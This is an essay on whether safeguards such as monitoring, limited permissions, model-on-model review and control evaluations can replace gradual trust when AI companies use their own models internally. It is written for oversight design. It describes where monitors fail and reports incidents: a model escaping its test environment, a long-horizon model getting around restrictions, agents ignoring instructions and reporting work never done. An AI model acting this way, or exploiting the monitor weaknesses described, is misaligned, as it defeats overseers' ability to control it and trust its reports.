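# AI Control Measures as a Substitute for Gradual Trust Inside AI Companies

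## How organizations extend trust, and what changes with AI inside its developer

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also use them internally to write software, run experiments and help build their successors. The companies delegate much of this work, letting a model carry it out without a person approving each step. Organizations usually delegate based on trust, which they usually build slowly. AI companies have delegated faster than that, and they compensate partly with control measures, which are safeguards meant to limit harm even if a model's aims are bad or unknown. People disagree about how far such safeguards can replace trust in the model itself, and their disagreement has roots in much older arguments about how employers deal with people.

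### How a person's authority widens

A new employee typically serves a probation period, during which the employer can end the contract more easily. A trainee surgeon operates first with a senior colleague in the room, later with one nearby, and eventually alone. A purchasing officer might be allowed to approve 1,000 dollars in the first year and 50,000 in the fifth. Arrangements like these produce earned trust, which is confidence that grows from watching how a person or system performs over time. They start with work where mistakes do little damage, and each increase in responsibility depends on what supervisors saw at the previous level.

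Other safeguards stay in place no matter how reliable a person proves to be. Separation of duties means that the clerk who adds a supplier to the books cannot also approve payments to that supplier, so fraud takes two people. In an audit, someone independent checks the records afterwards. Both apply even to a finance director who has held the job for thirty years. Ordinary organizations therefore never rely on trust alone, and a company that places checks around an AI model is following normal practice, except that it relies mainly on those checks from the first day.

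### What a performance record reveals

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the standard account of trust at work. It defines trust as one party's willingness to let another party's conduct harm it, because it expects the other to do something that matters to it. This willingness holds whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other.

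That last condition separates trust from things that resemble it. Two people can cooperate without trust if a powerful manager will punish whichever of them cheats, if nothing important is at stake, or if their interests happen to coincide. Someone can also be predictable without being trusted. If a boss always punishes employees who bring bad news, they know what to expect and so won't risk bringing it.

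In the model, how much one party trusts another depends on the first party's general propensity to trust and on three perceived qualities of the second:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone perform well in a particular domain. It does not carry over automatically: a company may trust an analyst with a forecast and not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. The paper's example is a mentor who helps a protégé without having to and without reward.
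- Integrity is adherence to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable. Someone who sticks faithfully to the principle of profit at any cost does not qualify, unless the other party accepts that principle.

How much risk one party takes in relying on another depends on how much it trusts the other party and how risky it perceives the situation to be. The outcomes then change how it sees the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Probation and rising spending limits work this way.

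A performance record is mostly evidence of ability, and only in the domain where the person has worked. It is also some evidence of integrity, since erratic conduct would cast doubt on a person's principles, but Mayer and colleagues point out that a person can be consistently self-serving. It may reveal very little about benevolence, because an employee who cares about the firm and one who merely wants the next promotion can produce the same years of good work. The two behave differently when helping the firm requires a personal sacrifice and nobody is looking. Mayer and colleagues expect evidence of benevolence to build up late, through repeated dealings, while judgments of integrity matter more at the start, when third-party reports are often the only evidence available.

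Controls make the record even harder to interpret. If someone behaves well because of strict supervision, their good behavior shows that the supervision works, but not how they would behave without it.

An AI model can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, whether or not it has motives in the human sense. Misalignment is the practical counterpart of poor benevolence or integrity in a person. A developer who watches a model complete ten thousand programming tasks learns a great deal about its ability to program but gets much weaker evidence about its aims.

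### Whether control replaces trust, supports it or erodes it

Management scholars have argued for decades about whether trust and formal control substitute for each other, mostly with evidence from supervisors and staff or from firms in alliances. *Trust and Control Interrelations* (Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema, 2007) traces the substitution view through a long tradition in management research. On this view, an organization needs formal control when trust is low and can save the cost of it when trust is high. Some findings fit this view, including Costa's earlier finding that members of work teams who trusted one another monitored one another less. But the 2007 paper concluded that various attempts to show substitution had produced no consistent evidence for it.

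In contrast, Das and Teng (1998), in *Between trust and control*, argued that a firm entering an alliance needs confidence that its partner will cooperate, and that trust and control are separate sources of this confidence that supplement each other. Control mechanisms also affect the level of trust, and the level of trust changes how well the mechanisms work. This scheme is attractive for AI because a company with little trust in a model could still be confident enough to delegate to it if its controls were strong enough.

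Evidence that control and trust support each other is fairly strong, at least between firms. Cao and Lumineau (2015), in *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance*, pooled 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organizations. Relationships with more contractual governance tended to have more trust, and contracts, trust and shared norms jointly reduced opportunism. One plausible reason, which Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema report from earlier work, is that clear rules and measures create a track record by which people can judge each other. Lumineau, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Control and Trust Dynamics in and between Organizations*, describe a case study of one example, Magnum Photos, a photographer-owned cooperative that has lasted more than 75 years. It screens new members for shared values, defines copyright precisely and limits members'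 autonomy.

Whether control can substitute for trust seems to depend on the kind of control. *Trust, Control, and Risk* (Şengün and Wasti, 2007) tested Das and Teng's ideas using supply agreements between pharmacies and drug warehouses in Turkey. Output control substituted for trust, whereas social control, which works through common goals and norms, complemented it. Most safeguards that AI companies use on models are closer to output control.

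*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports the best-known support for the claim that control erodes trust. In its laboratory game, one player, the agent, started with 120 points and chose how many to give up for the other player, the principal, who received two points for each one given up. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum, although a purely selfish agent would have given more. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points on average when free and about 17.5 when the minimum was imposed. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a signal of distrust. The effect of control on the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall with the minimum, because a higher minimum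 also extracts more from people who would have given almost nothing. Later experiments also found that agents gave less under control, but the effect disappeared when both players were bound by the same minimum. This suggests that people mind what the control implies about them more than the constraint itself.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI models. The erosion result depends on a person taking offense, and there is no good reason to assume that a model's effort drops for the same cause, so AI companies may lose less by imposing controls than employers do. However, *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 alliances, reports that contracts work best when uncertainty about the partner's behavior is low to moderate. A company would want safeguards in place of trust when that uncertainty is high.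 This finding may not apply to technical barriers, because contracts work mostly by promising consequences later, while a barrier blocks an action whether or not the other side cares about consequences.

In 2023, Lumineau and colleagues still treated the relationship between control and trust as an open question. They said the core challenge for the field was to understand when the two complement, undermine or replace each other. For AI, the definition of trust from Mayer and colleagues at least makes it possible to say precisely how control could substitute for trust. Control reduces the company's vulnerability without producing trust in their sense, so the company can delegate the same task while accepting less risk from the model's intentions. Its remaining vulnerability shifts to the safeguards and the people who run them.

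### What a model may touch inside the company that built it

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. Some authors define it more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) count only systems available exclusively to the developing organization. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models on public sale that also do safety-critical work in-house. Their wider definition is based on the work the model does, which is the better test for questions of delegation because public availability does not make a model less able to damage a training run.

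AI systems can have extensive access inside the company that develops them. Kwon and Casper list permission to read private code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and connect with other AI systems in the company. Training runs use computing power, which is scarce, expensive and necessary for building new models. Charnock and colleagues add generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research, and maintaining the infrastructure on which the company develops and runs its systems. Kwon and Casper note that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the AI-written share of the company's code at about 90%.

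Internal versions may also have fewer restrictions than the customer product. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and an employee with the right permissions can rewrite a model's standing instructions. The usual justification is that the users are known staff in an environment the company controls. This is a reasonable answer to misuse by strangers, but it doesn't address misalignment, where the danger comes from the model.

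Some of this work also affects how well the company can notice trouble later. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, leave weaknesses in code or corrupt its successors' training data. In a bank, the equivalent would be a new hire who handles payments, helps write the audit manual and trains next year's recruits. Kwon and Casper argue that once a system can call on other systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

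### How a model differs from a new employee

The comparison between an AI and a new employee fails in at least three ways, though it is a natural one and companies invite it when they speak of AI interns and AI researchers.

A developer can run many copies of one model at once. If an employee makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 100,000 tasks and completes 2,000 tasks a year, the employer should expect to see it about once in fifty years. Copies of a model with the same error rate, completing a million tasks a month between them, would make the mistake about ten times a month. The copies also share their faults. Separation of duties relies on two people being unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time, and that assumption is much weaker when both are the same model. Copying also lets the employer put a model through thousands of trial tasks in a day before giving it any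 real ones.

Developers also replace their leading models within months, about the length of an ordinary probation period. Kwon and Casper observe that, between replacements, a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to others without the checkpoints that a public release imposes. An earlier version's record is some evidence about its successor, particularly if the training methods are similar, but it is weaker evidence than the successor's own record. If evidence of good intentions arrives late in a relationship, as Mayer and colleagues propose, many models will be replaced before much of it accumulates.

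Organizations also rely on penalties. An employee who steals or sabotages risks dismissal, a ruined reputation and prison, and much of the cooperation between people who barely know each other depends on that threat. A model has no salary, license or liberty to lose, and legal liability for what it does falls on the company or its staff. The developer can withdraw or retrain the model, but it cannot assume that this prospect deters a model as dismissal deters a person. Audits are weaker for the same reason. Research cited by Charnock and colleagues indicates that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so auditing people has some effect before the audit begins. With a model, a company can confidently rely on an audit only to find out what has happened.

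A developer can do things to a model that no employer could do to a person: record everything it writes, put it through staged situations, cut off its access in the middle of a task, or restore an earlier version. These powers make it plausible that monitoring, limited permissions, review of one model's work by another, and tests of the safeguards themselves could replace much of the time that organizations take to build trust in people.

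The central question is whether a company can delegate to a model in reversible stages without first trusting it, and whether that arrangement would survive commercial pressure and research carried out largely by AI systems. One answer is that nothing can replace gradual trust, and a model should gain independence through use, as people do. Another is that good enough safeguards can replace trust, so a company may delegate to a model whose aims it does not know. The third is that a company racing its competitors should not be the only judge of whether a model has earned trust or whether safeguards are good enough, and needs limits set from outside.

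## The view that trust should be earned through use

The case for letting AI models gain independence on the job draws on the history of earlier technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and because they expect its largest effects to take decades, since organizations change slowly. The word does not imply that AI will matter little, as they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

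On this view, ordinary adoption is a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, its owner shuts it down and somebody redesigns it. Nobody would let a system that takes orders this literally make important decisions. This is like an employee's probation, except that many separate buyers and users do the supervising.

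### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who expect sudden upheaval treat several processes that move at different speeds as one. Progress in methods produces new techniques, such as large language models, that widen what computers can do. Companies then have to turn these methods into applications, or products that someone can use for a particular job. People and firms decide whether to adopt these products, and widespread adoption may require firms to reorganize and laws to change. A laboratory might release a better language model, but a software firm could need a year to build a tool for hospital discharge notes on top of it, and hospitals could need several more years to change their routines and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

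Their main historical example is electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes how many people use a technology from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures are old, but the distinction is still useful because a company that uses AI all day is in a different position from one whose staff try it once a week.

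### Why high-stakes uses should spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption even further where errors could do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test because developers can't easily foresee every condition the models will encounter. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

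Learning by doing is also slower when mistakes hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because developers could expand the driving only as far as was safe at each stage.

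Regulators and markets also push companies toward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Cruise, a self-driving company with a more aggressive approach than its rival Waymo, fell behind largely because it lost its license, and that poor safety contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving unit. A handful of car companies is weak evidence that safer companies generally do better, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample themselves. Social media companies neglected safety for years without much penalty, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a particular product than it is to trace a car crash.

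### Control as a growing part of people's jobs

If machines take over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the work left to people to be controlling AI. Work changed in a similar way after the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual labor, whereas factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and responding to breakdowns. People would also spend more time specifying what AI systems should do, as anyone who has outsourced software development might expect.

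The essay treats the necessary control measures as ordinary engineering. Auditing checks a system before deployment or at intervals, and monitoring lets people step in when its behavior departs from what they expect. The essay borrows the principle of least privilege from cybersecurity, under which a user or program gets only the access its present task needs. It adds circuit breakers that halt operations at a set threshold, actions that people can reverse, and simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring a person to approve every action as a general solution, because they expect the person to end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor.

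Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to control measures, and would recommend many of the same ones as someone who wants safeguards to replace trust. But they also want a system to prove itself in small matters before it gets large ones. This works well against a system that is clumsy or too literal, but less well against one that behaves properly while the stakes are low and differently later. They accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and think that developers have the advantage, partly because developers can examine a model's internals. They also want defenses outside the model, such as secure infrastructure. Their confidence about this kind of failure therefore comes from control measures rather than from the model's record.

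### The 2026 revision

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organization, STABL. They plot views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. Many AI chief executives take its power seriously but give little weight to the obstacles, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and institutions do the opposite. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They still expect the pace of transformation to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capability. But they now stress that institutions need serious reform to remain stabilizing, and that aligning models is only one of many defenses society needs.

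The larger change concerns research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor treated the speed of progress in methods as not directly relevant to AI's impact, because they saw benefits and risks as coming mainly from deployment. They thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden jump. The 2026 statement makes measuring the automation of AI research the first item on the research agenda, partly to get early warning of its effects.

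Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI has made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they acknowledge that companies use agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to make AI systems faster and more efficient. They also accept that automating research would bring dramatic returns if the remaining bottlenecks turn out to be easy to remove.

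Their evidence for the chasm comes mostly from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by a team that also included Narayanan. For each of two unpublished papers, the team gave an agent the research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, left over half the model budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length.

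Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that their well-known position could have influenced the work. However, repeating one task with a different model produced similar failures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a comparable result from the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

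If open-ended work stays slow, it limits how much AI research as a whole can speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Making half of AI research a hundred times faster would not quite double its pace, but doing the same for nine tenths of it would raise the pace about ninefold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much of the work agents can take over.

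Even if models never match human researchers' judgment, a company could still delegate engineering to them. Writing code and running experiments requires much of the access that makes internal deployment risky, so a model could do serious damage well before it could write a good research paper.

### Brakes that mostly work from outside

Most of the constraints in the 2025 essay apply to organizations that buy AI from someone else. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster model improvement from the wider effects on society, which depend mostly on deployment and adoption. Customers, regulators, liability and the need to retrain staff all slow the wider effects, but they do much less to slow a company that uses its own model to build the next one.

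No outside customer sees that work, so none can refuse to pay for it. If a model damages an experiment, usually nobody outside the company has grounds to sue. Retraining is also easier, because the staff are experts in the technology and can change the model to suit the job or the job to suit the model. Narayanan and Kapoor give privacy as one reason why AI has to learn each industry's work separately, since organizations hesitate to share sensitive data with AI companies. An AI company using its own model doesn't have this obstacle. The same people can invent a method, build the application and adopt it without waiting for anyone else.

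Regulation is weaker inside AI companies partly by design. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it, with some exceptions such as transparency requirements. But internal deployment is both use and development. Like a model working in a hospital, a model that edits code and starts training runs is doing a job with real access, even though it produces another model.

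The pace of AI adoption inside these companies also fits poorly with slow diffusion. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation was absent. Yet AI already writes most of Anthropic's code. In *When AI builds itself*, the company describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and warns that AI capable of building its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI systems join it. That is only a forecast, but if building advanced AI counts as a consequential task, software engineering at AI companies already looks like an exception to the slow pattern.

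### What a developer loses by moving too fast

The best reply is that an AI company is its own customer. If a model writes broken code or ruins an experiment, the company loses computing power and staff time, and may fall behind its competitors. It also finds out sooner than a hospital would, because its staff know what such failures look like. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." The same reasoning applies when a company uses its own models.

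AI agents' uneven performance gives a company a practical reason to delegate selectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents speed up its research and where they still struggle. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the system that runs finished models. A sensible manager would let agents watch training runs long before letting them rewrite inference code unsupervised. *Lossy self-improvement* adds that putting more agents and computing power on one problem brings more loss and repetition. If this is right, a company gains less from rushing than forecasts of explosive progress imply.

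However, an unreliable agent can be worth using widely. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 50 dollars in computing power and 100 dollars of a researcher's time to check, while doing the task by hand costs 450 dollars. If 46% of attempts succeed, the company pays about 326 dollars per success, so it saves money by delegating even though most attempts fail. The company's own interest gives it a reason to check the agent's work, but not necessarily to expand the agent's use slowly.

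Earning trust through use also requires checks that catch failures. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a test in which nine leading agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on scientific problems from US national laboratories. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Most of these papers were in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, so the failure rate may not carry over to AI development. But a false result that looks finished does a company no harm until someone relies on it, and by then other work may depend on it.

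Companies have the least incentive to prevent damage that falls on other people. A hidden flaw that passes from one model to its successor could reach the public without slowing the company down, and tracing it back would be at least as hard as tracing the harms of social media. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute races to the bottom on safety to companies' ability to push the costs onto others, and they propose regulation that makes companies bear those costs. By that reasoning, regulators would have to look at how AI companies use their own models during development, although the 2025 essay mostly advised them not to focus there.

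## The view that safeguards can stand in for trust

An AI company may replace a model before anyone has learned much about its aims, so a company that waited for each model to earn its trust might never delegate important work. A company could instead accept that the model might try to do harm, and arrange the model's work so that an attempt would probably fail or do little damage. People who take this view think a company can decide what to delegate without knowing whether the model is misaligned.

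### Why delegate to a model with uncertain aims

The best argument for this view is that safeguards are easier to study than a model's goals. Engineers can check whether an isolated environment lets a program reach the internet, fix it if it does, and check again after every change. Nobody has a comparable check for what goals a model will pursue in situations it has never encountered. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers it an open question whether current training methods can reliably solve problems with the goals that models learn. If the question stays open for years, a company that waits for an answer will be waiting through many generations of models.

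Safeguards also outlast the models they were built for. A company has to retest its monitoring software and permission system with each new model, but this is quicker than building a track record from nothing.

The same barrier also works against several causes of harm, and the company doesn't need to know which one is present. An agent without access to the company's main training data can't corrupt it, whether the agent is misaligned, careless, or manipulated by an outsider.

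Refusing to delegate can make a company less safe, too. AI agents can write monitoring software and probe a company's defenses for weaknesses, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work. A company that kept untrusted models away from this work would lose their help in making later models safer. But a hidden flaw in safety work could do more damage than one almost anywhere else, so the argument for delegating is stronger when people can check the results.

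### Four measures and what each relies on

People cannot read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies use other models to read it and pass suspicious cases to staff. In the cautious version, the reader is a trusted model, usually a weaker one, that the company is confident will not deliberately cause harm. The worker is an untrusted model, usually more capable, for which the company lacks that confidence. This works only if the weaker model can recognize harm in the stronger model's work and somebody acts on its warnings in time. A weak model can probably recognize an attempt to delete a database, but it is much less likely to notice a subtle flaw in the design of an experiment.

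In August 2026 OpenAI described a layered system of this general kind. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These times are short enough to save an experiment that would go wrong over several days, but too long to stop an agent from deleting files. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

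Results from an earlier OpenAI monitoring system are encouraging but limited. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by the company's own tests, and none at the highest level of severity. It also flagged every case that employees had reported themselves, but this is an easy standard, since employees report only what they notice. The system reviewed work after the agent had done it, so it could limit the damage from a harmful action but not prevent the action.

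Monitoring also offers no protection when a company doesn't use it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had underestimated what an unreleased model could do, and so was not monitoring it when it got out of its test environment.

The company also needs confidence in the monitor, which comes partly from the monitor's limited abilities and partly from experience of using it. The arrangement therefore still depends on earned trust, but in an older, weaker model, where trust is easier to establish.

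Permissions limit the damage that an agent can do if nobody catches it. A permission tier is a defined level of access and independence, with conditions for entering and leaving it. Every tier should follow least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. This relies on the company knowing what each task needs, on the barriers holding, and on permissions lapsing when a task ends. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that human employees tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old rights when they change jobs, which security specialists call privilege creep. They add that organizations often choose AI because it can process far more information than a person. In those cases, least privilege gives up some of the benefit of using AI, because that benefit depends partly on wide access.

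Tighter restrictions can slow work sharply, at least for a while. In August 2026 OpenAI moved Astra, a model it was then developing, into more secure environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Much of the fall probably came from the move itself, since many jobs had to wait for engineers to adapt them. Tight permissions should slow work less once the move is complete.

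When a weak monitor cannot follow the work, a company can have a second untrusted model review it. OpenAI, for example, has used its most capable models to monitor its coding agents. A capable reviewer understands more, but the company must also assume that the worker and the reviewer will not fail together. They might share a blind spot because they learned from similar data, or they might pursue the same unintended aim. A reviewer that catches nine in ten flaws in code written by people could catch only half of those that a copy of itself introduces. The company would then miss five times as many flaws as it expected.

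Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other, much as colleagues might notice when something is wrong with one of them. This should reduce shared failures, although it will not remove them if the vendors train on much the same text. AI companies face a particular difficulty, because they would have to show their most valuable code to a competitor's model. They could instead run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, but it may be less capable. Review by an untrusted model also uses computing power, and it takes up researchers' time whenever the reviewer objects to sound work.

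A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the model tried to cause harm. Evaluators assume the worst about the model's aims instead of testing them. The results help the company decide whether to rely on its other measures, but the evaluation itself doesn't prevent harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguards are weak, and combined tests can expose problems that arise only when safeguards interact.

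The main assumption behind a control evaluation is that the test's attempts to get around the safeguards are at least as resourceful as the model's own would be. If they aren't, the safeguards will look better than they are. Control evaluations also require skilled staff and delay the work. A limited number of trials can support only a limited conclusion, and the result goes out of date when the model or its access changes.

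None of the four measures is good enough alone. Stix and colleagues recommend a "Swiss cheese" approach to internal deployment, in which a company layers imperfect safeguards so that each catches failures the others miss. The added protection depends on the safeguards having different weaknesses, an assumption that review by an untrusted model also relies on.

### How safeguards and trust trade off

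A simple formula shows how the measures fit together. The expected harm from a batch of work is

**N × a × (1 − d) × h**

where

- *N* is the number of tasks,
- *a* is the rate of harmful attempts, as a share of tasks,
- *d* is the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards catch in time,
- *h* is the average harm from each attempt that they do not catch.

Earned trust is evidence about *a*. A long good record gives the company reason to believe that *a* is low, though it does not make the model less likely to attempt harm. Monitoring raises *d*, as does review by another model if the two models do not fail together. Limiting permissions lowers *h*, because an agent with little access can do little damage. Control evaluations provide evidence about *d*, and about *h* if they also measure how far an uncaught attempt could get.

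OpenAI divides its safeguards in nearly the same way. Alignment work makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security limits what a model can reach. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) relies on fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits for evidence about *a*, and explains where each falls short.

Suppose that a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks and that they attempt something harmful in 1 of every 10,000. The company should expect ten attempts. If its safeguards catch 90% of them in time, one will get through. If they catch 99%, the expected number falls to 0.1, or one for every ten batches of this size. With an average harm of $50,000 for each uncaught attempt, expected harm falls from $50,000 to $5,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

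The company would gain exactly as much if *a* fell to 1 in 100,000 while *d* stayed at 0.9. In this sense, better safeguards can fully replace greater trust. Tighter permissions that cut *h* to $5,000 would also have the same effect. But if the company responds to better safeguards by delegating ten times as many tasks, the extra tasks cancel the gain.

A company that can stop when it catches an attempt at harm can limit its expected losses even though it doesn't know *a*, because the model's aims are uncertain. If agents attempted harm in 1 of every 100 tasks, 100,000 tasks would include 1,000 attempts, and ten would get through even with *d* at 0.99. But a sensible company would not carry on while its safeguards caught the other 990. If it stops at the first attempt it catches, the expected number of uncaught attempts before then is at most (1 − *d*) / *d*, however often the model tries.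 This is about 0.11 when *d* is 0.9 and about 0.01 when *d* is 0.99. This limit is probably the strongest reason to think that revocable delegation can work without trust.

The limit depends on demanding conditions. The safeguards must have the same chance of catching each attempt, and staff must not dismiss a caught attempt as a glitch. They must also stop the work, and if they later resume it, the count starts again. Running thousands of copies of the AI at once creates a further problem, because many could attempt harm before the first alert reaches anyone.

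### When the average misleads

Expected harm is a good guide when a company can absorb its losses. If an agent ruins an experiment, the company can repeat it, and over many batches its actual losses will come close to the average. But some harms are irreversible, such as outsiders copying a dangerous model.

In the example with *d* at 0.99, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 10% in a single batch and about 63% over ten batches. If a single uncaught attempt could do irreversible harm, an average of 0.1 uncaught attempts per batch is misleadingly reassuring.

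An average for *h* can hide the same problem. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 uncaught attempts cost $1,000 each and the other costs a billion dollars. The average is about $1 million, far more than the usual harm and far less than the rare one. A company that budgeted for the average would be far too cautious about most of its work and unprepared for the disaster. It should calculate the two kinds of harm separately and, for the irreversible kind, withhold access or require a person's approval.

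Stix and colleagues concentrated on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides when they looked for lessons in other industries, because they thought harm from these was most similar to harm from AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly it can spread. If that comparison is right, irreversible harm deserves a separate limit even when it looks very unlikely.

The average also misleads when *d* falls as models become more capable. A company may measure *d* carefully with one model and then use the same safeguards on a better one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model able to work for long periods got around restrictions where earlier models would have given up, and that checks on individual actions missed the purpose of a whole sequence. OpenAI then had a monitor review the entire course of the work. When it replayed a small set of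 earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. So a company can raise *d* again, but in this case OpenAI did not learn that *d* had fallen until something had gone wrong.

A small fall in *d* can outweigh a real improvement in the model. If a new model attempts harm half as often as the old one, but safeguards catch 95% of its attempts instead of 99%, the share that gets through rises from 1% to 5% and expected harm is 2.5 times as high. The company will probably also give a better model more tasks and more important ones, which raises *N* and *h*.

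The value of *d* may also vary from moment to moment. Mistakes can happen more or less any time, but a misaligned agent has most reason to act when the safeguards are weakest. For a misaligned agent, the company should therefore use the lowest value of *d*, which may be much lower than the average.

### A ladder of permissions for a research agent

A company could apply these ideas by giving an AI research agent more authority in steps. The version below is an illustration and does not describe any company's policy.

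| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Events that move it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Propose | Read selected code and results, and write plans and code in isolation. A person runs everything. | Tests of basic ability, and complete logs of the agent's work. | The agent seeks access outside its task. It loses all access until an investigation ends. |
| 2. Experiment | Run small experiments in isolation, with a fixed computing budget and no internet. | Useful work at step 1, and a control evaluation of the isolation and the monitor with this model. | Monitoring lapses, or staff cannot explain how the agent used its computing power. |
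| 3. Contribute | Change shared research code and start medium-sized training runs. Another model reviews every change and people review a sample. | A new control evaluation at this level of access, evidence that the reviewer catches this agent's flaws, and a successful rehearsal of undoing its changes. | Reviewers miss a harmful change, or staff no longer understand a safety-critical part of the system. |
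| 4. Direct | Plan projects lasting weeks, start large training runs within a quota, and assign work to other agents. It has no authority over its own permissions, its monitors or the safety tests of later models. | A safety case that people outside the research team accept, and several kinds of evidence about the model's aims. | Safeguards catch a serious attempt at harm, a control evaluation fails, or the company retrains the model. |

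At step 1, a person decides whether to run anything, so the company isn't yet delegating. From step 2 on, the agent acts without approval for each action. Two of the conditions draw on *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which recommends that developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems even as AI takes over the work. It also recommends that they be able to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

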